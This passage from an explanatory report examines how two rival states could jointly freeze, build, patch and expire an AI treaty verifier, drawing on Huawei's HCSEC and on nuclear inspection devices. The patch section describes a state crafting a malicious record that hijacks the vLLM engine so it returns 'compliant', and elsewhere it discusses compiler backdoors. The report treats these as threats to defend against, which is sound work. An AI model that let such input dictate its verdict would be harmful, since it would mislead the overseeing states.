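In *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems*, Shi, Wen and colleagues describe the work from Huawei's side. Four of the five authors worked at the company. They fixed some differences between builds in the source or the build settings. For others, they intercepted the build tools' calls to the operating system so that a compiler requesting the time always received the same value. They documented the remaining differences and left them in place.

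| System | Identical files before | Identical files after | Differences explained but not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, platform A | 32% | 100% | 0 |
| System 1, platform B | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| System 2 | 83% | 99.70% | 6 files |
| System 3 | 88% | 99.99% | 1 file |
| CentOS 7.8, a Linux distribution | 85.87% | 94.56% | 5,021 files |

The paper's abstract reports that the Huawei results rose from less than 50% to 100%, but only one of the three systems started below 50%. The abstract's 99% figure for CentOS counts explained differences as successes. For two states that need equal measurements, the relevant figure is the share of identical files, which was about 94.7% after a small further fix.

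Still, Huawei's case is good evidence that a supplier can make very large commercial systems reproducible when an important customer insists. By 2021, 239 of its products used interception. The method worked particularly well because one setting covers every program that reads the time. Auditors could also remove a setting and see what changed.

The audit would not satisfy two rivals, though. Huawei supplied the auditors with a ready-made virtual machine, compilers included, so a corrupted compiler would have produced the same backdoor in both builds. The interception tool also joins the trusted computing base, because it changes the information the build programs receive. Shi and colleagues could not obtain the source of packages from other companies and recorded only their names and versions. Two states would also lack the source of NVIDIA's libraries, although they could at least record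 the hashes as well.

### Nuclear inspection devices

Researchers in nuclear arms control instead tried a program and a computer small enough for both sides to examine. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Gamma rays from the container would show this, but would also reveal design secrets. The researchers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a device that analyzes the measurement and shows only a result such as "match" or "no match". Two states face the same problem with an AI verifier that reads secret records and returns a verdict.

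Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed CIVET, which kept its program in read-only memory that inspectors could check and had no permanent memory for storing the secret measurement. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, compared an object's radiation with a template recorded earlier from a trusted item. Researchers at Princeton University later built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later.

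The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, while an H100 GPU has 80 billion. The 6502 can address only 65,536 bytes at a time, and the vLLM server described earlier loaded about 11,000 times that much CPU code. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that engineers can reliably photograph the circuits of simple chips with large features. For the most advanced chips, they know of no way to do this that leaves the chip usable, and no way to prove that two chips are identical.

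Cankaya writes in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to get rivals to trust the same electronics, and have failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Keeping a program small lets both rivals read its code, but they still need a way to trust the hardware that runs it.

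Two states could use this approach for the gate that releases the AI verifier's verdicts. A 1975 processor could compare three answers and send one bit at noon each day. It could not run a language model, so the inference server would need an arrangement closer to HCSEC, but controlled by both states.

### A joint procedure

Suppose that the two states want to freeze one release of an AI verifier. They could proceed as follows:

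1. They write one list of everything that goes into the system, including source files, build scripts, compilers, settings, weights and NVIDIA's closed files. Each entry has a SHA-256 hash, and each state obtains its own copy of the files.
2. Each state reviews the source with its own engineers and AI models, without seeing the other's notes.
3. They exchange findings, agree on fixes, review the fixes and update the list.
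4. Each state compiles the system at home, on its own machines, with no network connection and a starting compiler of its choice.
5. They compare the resulting measurements. If these differ, they compare the intermediate files to find the first one that does not match.
6. Both sign a short document that contains the hash of the list, the expected measurement and an expiry date.
7. Engineers from both states load the release onto the machine together.
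8. Each state sends the machine a fresh random number, checks the attestation report and submits no records unless the measurement matches.

HCSEC's first attempt to match a build shows why the states should build from the same complete set of files they reviewed. The second step takes the longest. If all 38 people at a centre the size of HCSEC did nothing but read, one pass over the 5 million lines of the compiled stack would take about four and a half months, and the twelve passes estimated earlier would take more than four years. The states would need larger teams, far less code to review, or a lot of help from AI.

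The fifth step has a small trap. If Washington announces its measurement first, Beijing can repeat it without having built anything. Allies who rely on two independent builds would then have only one. The states can prevent this by committing to their answers before revealing them. With the toy hash from earlier, the remainder after division by 97, suppose that both builds give the measurement 39:

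| | Measurement | Secret random number | Joined | Value exchanged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 39 | 52 | 3952 | 72 |
| Beijing | 39 | 17 | 3917 | 37 |

Once both states have received each other's value from the last column, they reveal their measurements and random numbers, and each recalculates the other's value. With a real hash function and a long random number, neither state can work out the other's measurement in advance or change its own afterward. They could exchange their lists of flaws in the same way, but a state could still leave a useful flaw off its list.

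For the sixth step, Cankaya points out that a very small device can check whether both sides have signed a program, even if running that program is complex. The loading machine could therefore have a simple, separately reviewed component that refuses any program without two valid signatures.

Mismatches will also occur when nobody is cheating. Cankaya warns that a failed hash check does not show whether the cause was an attack, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the states treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they always accept technical excuses, a state can use them to hide cheating. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on how much each side must disclose as an investigation continues.

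### An urgent security patch

Suppose the states freeze a release in January. In July, someone publishes a flaw in the part of vLLM that reads incoming data. A state under inspection could now craft a record that takes control of the engine and makes it return "compliant". Keeping the frozen release would leave the known flaw in place, but installing the latest vLLM would mean running software that neither state has reviewed.

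#### How often this would happen

The components change quickly. The vLLM project aims for a release every two weeks. Linux has a major release every nine or ten weeks and smaller updates about once a week. NVIDIA usually publishes security bulletins for its GPU drivers about once a quarter. The Linux project has issued several thousand vulnerability numbers a year since 2024, partly because it assigns one to almost any bug fix that might affect security.

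Most of these flaws would not matter to the AI verifier. A rough estimate of the ones that would is

`urgent flaws = published flaws × share in the compiled code × share an attacker can reach`

The server compiles about 2 million of Linux's 28.4 million lines, or 7%. If the Linux project publishes 3,000 flaws a year and they are spread evenly through the code, about 210 would be in the compiled part. If an attacker who can only submit records can reach 1% of those, about two a year would be urgent. The 1% is a guess, and flaws are not actually spread evenly. The reachable share would be higher for vLLM, which handles the records directly. AI tools have also made flaws easier to find, so the states should probably plan for several urgent patches a year.

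#### Four responses

| Response | Likely time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the release but refuse the type of input that triggers the flaw | Hours | Another input may trigger it too |
| Stop the AI verifier | Minutes | Nobody gets verdicts in the meantime |
| Add a small patch that both states have reviewed | Days or weeks | Reviewers are in a hurry |
| Move to the latest release | Months | Most of the earlier review no longer applies |

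A small patch requires far less reading than an update. Suppose the patch changes 40 lines and each reviewer reads the 5,000 lines around it. One pass takes 25 hours, so several people from each state could finish within a week and then rebuild the release. If vLLM keeps changing as fast as it did in June 2026, an update after six months would include about 11,500 changes. If each affects 50 lines, reviewers would have to read 575,000 lines, 115 times as many as for the patch.

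The states should review even urgent patches. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the fix introduced another major problem, a command that turned off additional layers of protection. The board attributed this to poor security awareness, but a hostile supplier could do it on purpose. A state could even withhold a flaw it found in the original review and publish it at a convenient moment, hoping its rival would check the patch less carefully.

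A fix written for the newest version may not fit the frozen one until somebody adapts it. After several such patches, the two states would be running a version of vLLM that nobody else uses or tests. They can reduce this problem for Linux by freezing a long-term release, which Linux developers keep patching for at least two years.

#### Stopping and catching up

In an emergency, either state should be able to stop the AI verifier immediately. The gate that releases verdicts could require a new signature from both states every day, so either could stop the verifier by not signing. But a state that planned to break the agreement could then shut the verifier down first.

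In Cankaya's design for monitoring data centers, the inspected state continuously hands over hashes of its records, keeps the originals and must later produce a random selection of them. If the two states did this during a shutdown, neither could swap its records, and the patched AI verifier could examine them afterward. A two-week shutdown would then delay the verdicts by a few weeks instead of leaving a permanent gap. The states could also limit shutdown days per year and send human inspectors once a state exceeded the limit.

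Inspectors should also use the patched release to re-examine some of the older records. If the original release passed a record that the patched one fails, somebody might have used the flaw before it became public. Cankaya points out that an attacker would have to deceive both today's software and whatever the inspectors use later. This is an important advantage for two states with a frozen release, because an attacker can practise on an exact copy of it for months but not on its successor.

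#### Expiry dates

An expiry date prevents the states from putting off a difficult update forever. Huawei's equipment used an old operating system whose regular support was due to end in 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board criticized the company for not matching the lifetime of such components to the lifetime of its products. After the NCSC raised the problem, 18 months passed before anyone began to replace the system in British networks. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards. A year later, according to the Oversight Board, a quarter still needed fixing.

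The two states could set the expiry date no later than the day support ends for any main component. They should enforce it in their own client software and in the gate, because the host of a confidential VM can interfere with the VM's clock. Renewal would require two new signatures and another search for flaws, using the best AI models then available. Either state could end the monitoring by refusing to sign, but it would have to do so openly.

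### Is a frozen release workable?

Sceptics can make a good case from HCSEC's experience. The centre spent years on builds that did not match, found more vulnerabilities each year and had to start on a new codebase whenever an operator received a different version. AI software changes faster than telephone equipment. A frozen release would also become harder to keep using as GPUs fail, newer models need newer drivers, and engineers who know the old code leave.

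Much of this would not apply to two states with one AI verifier. HCSEC dealt with dozens of products in national networks that had to keep running, and replacing a component often required a site visit. The states would have a few identical machines in one guarded building, with no customers asking for new features. They could buy spare GPUs on the first day. A frozen release therefore seems workable for a year or two, with a handful of small patches. Keeping one for ten years would be much harder, mainly because the model would become too weak to judge the records of newer AI projects.

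#### Open development and bounties

Harack and colleagues, whose project is based at the University of Oxford, argue that rivals should develop parts of the inspection software together or in public. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Public development would also let other countries, companies and independent researchers search for flaws that the United States and China might miss. Harack's group suggests paying a large prize to the first person to report each flaw, which would reward speed. The prizes could rise with each version to attract more scrutiny.

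Publishing the code gives up little secrecy, because each state already has to show it to the other. They can still keep the test questions and the submitted records secret. The main weakness of offering prizes for finding flaws is that someone who finds a serious one could sell it to one of the states for more money. Prizes also work better for finding accidental mistakes than for finding a backdoor that only its author knows how to trigger. The states should offer most of the money before they freeze the release, when a fix does not yet require an emergency patch.

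#### Refusing foreign software

Cankaya takes a much stricter position in the MIRI paper. He classes foreign software as "always untrusted, even if inspected", unless it is formally verifiable. He applies the same rule to all foreign processors. He thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to defend their products against foreign governments, or even against their own.

The Underhanded C Contest gives him good reason to distrust inspection. But a state that followed the rule literally could not trust Linux, GCC or PyTorch, because people in many countries write them together. China could not rely on NVIDIA's GPUs either. Cankaya accepts this and limits the trusted part to very small devices, while separate systems check one another's results. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also proposes a design in which neither side has to trust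 the other's hardware. The design limits how much of a data center's output could come from undeclared work, which is a narrower task than judging what a set of training logs means.

Two states could apply the strict rule to the gate and the comparison device, where proofs are practical. They could jointly review the inference stack, where the separate systems could share a flaw.

### NVIDIA as a third party

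Even if two governments agreed on every step, they would still need NVIDIA's cooperation. The company would have to let engineers from both states read the source of its closed libraries and firmware, or at least let them reverse-engineer the binaries. It would have to keep the frozen driver's certificates and reference files valid. It would also have to sign any firmware fixes, since no one else can, and tell both governments about new flaws at the same time.

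Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance to a related request, to let rivals jointly check the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and their home governments would see any disclosure as an economic and perhaps a military risk. A driver's source code reveals less than a chip's design, but NVIDIA would probably raise the same objection.

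Huawei agreed to an inspection centre, HCSEC, because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. An order for a few AI verifiers would not give NVIDIA a comparable reason to agree. The American government would have more influence over NVIDIA, and China could offer or withhold access to its market. Copying HCSEC's structure might also make inspection easier for NVIDIA to accept. NVIDIA could own the building and keep the code inside it, while the two states chose and vetted the reviewers and decided what they examined.

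Patches are hard to arrange even if NVIDIA is willing to help. The states want any patch to an open-source component to change the frozen release as little as possible, but for a component they cannot read, a general release is again safer than one made for them, even though it changes much more code. NVIDIA could remove this conflict by letting both states read the source code of the fix and compile it themselves before NVIDIA signs the result.

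The sanctions on HCSEC also show the risk of relying on a supplier in one of the two countries. The US government could forbid NVIDIA to answer Chinese engineers' questions or to sign a fix for a flaw, which would then remain in the frozen system. Before relying on the AI verifier, China would probably want spare hardware, copies of every reference file, and the right to stop submitting records if NVIDIA's help ended.
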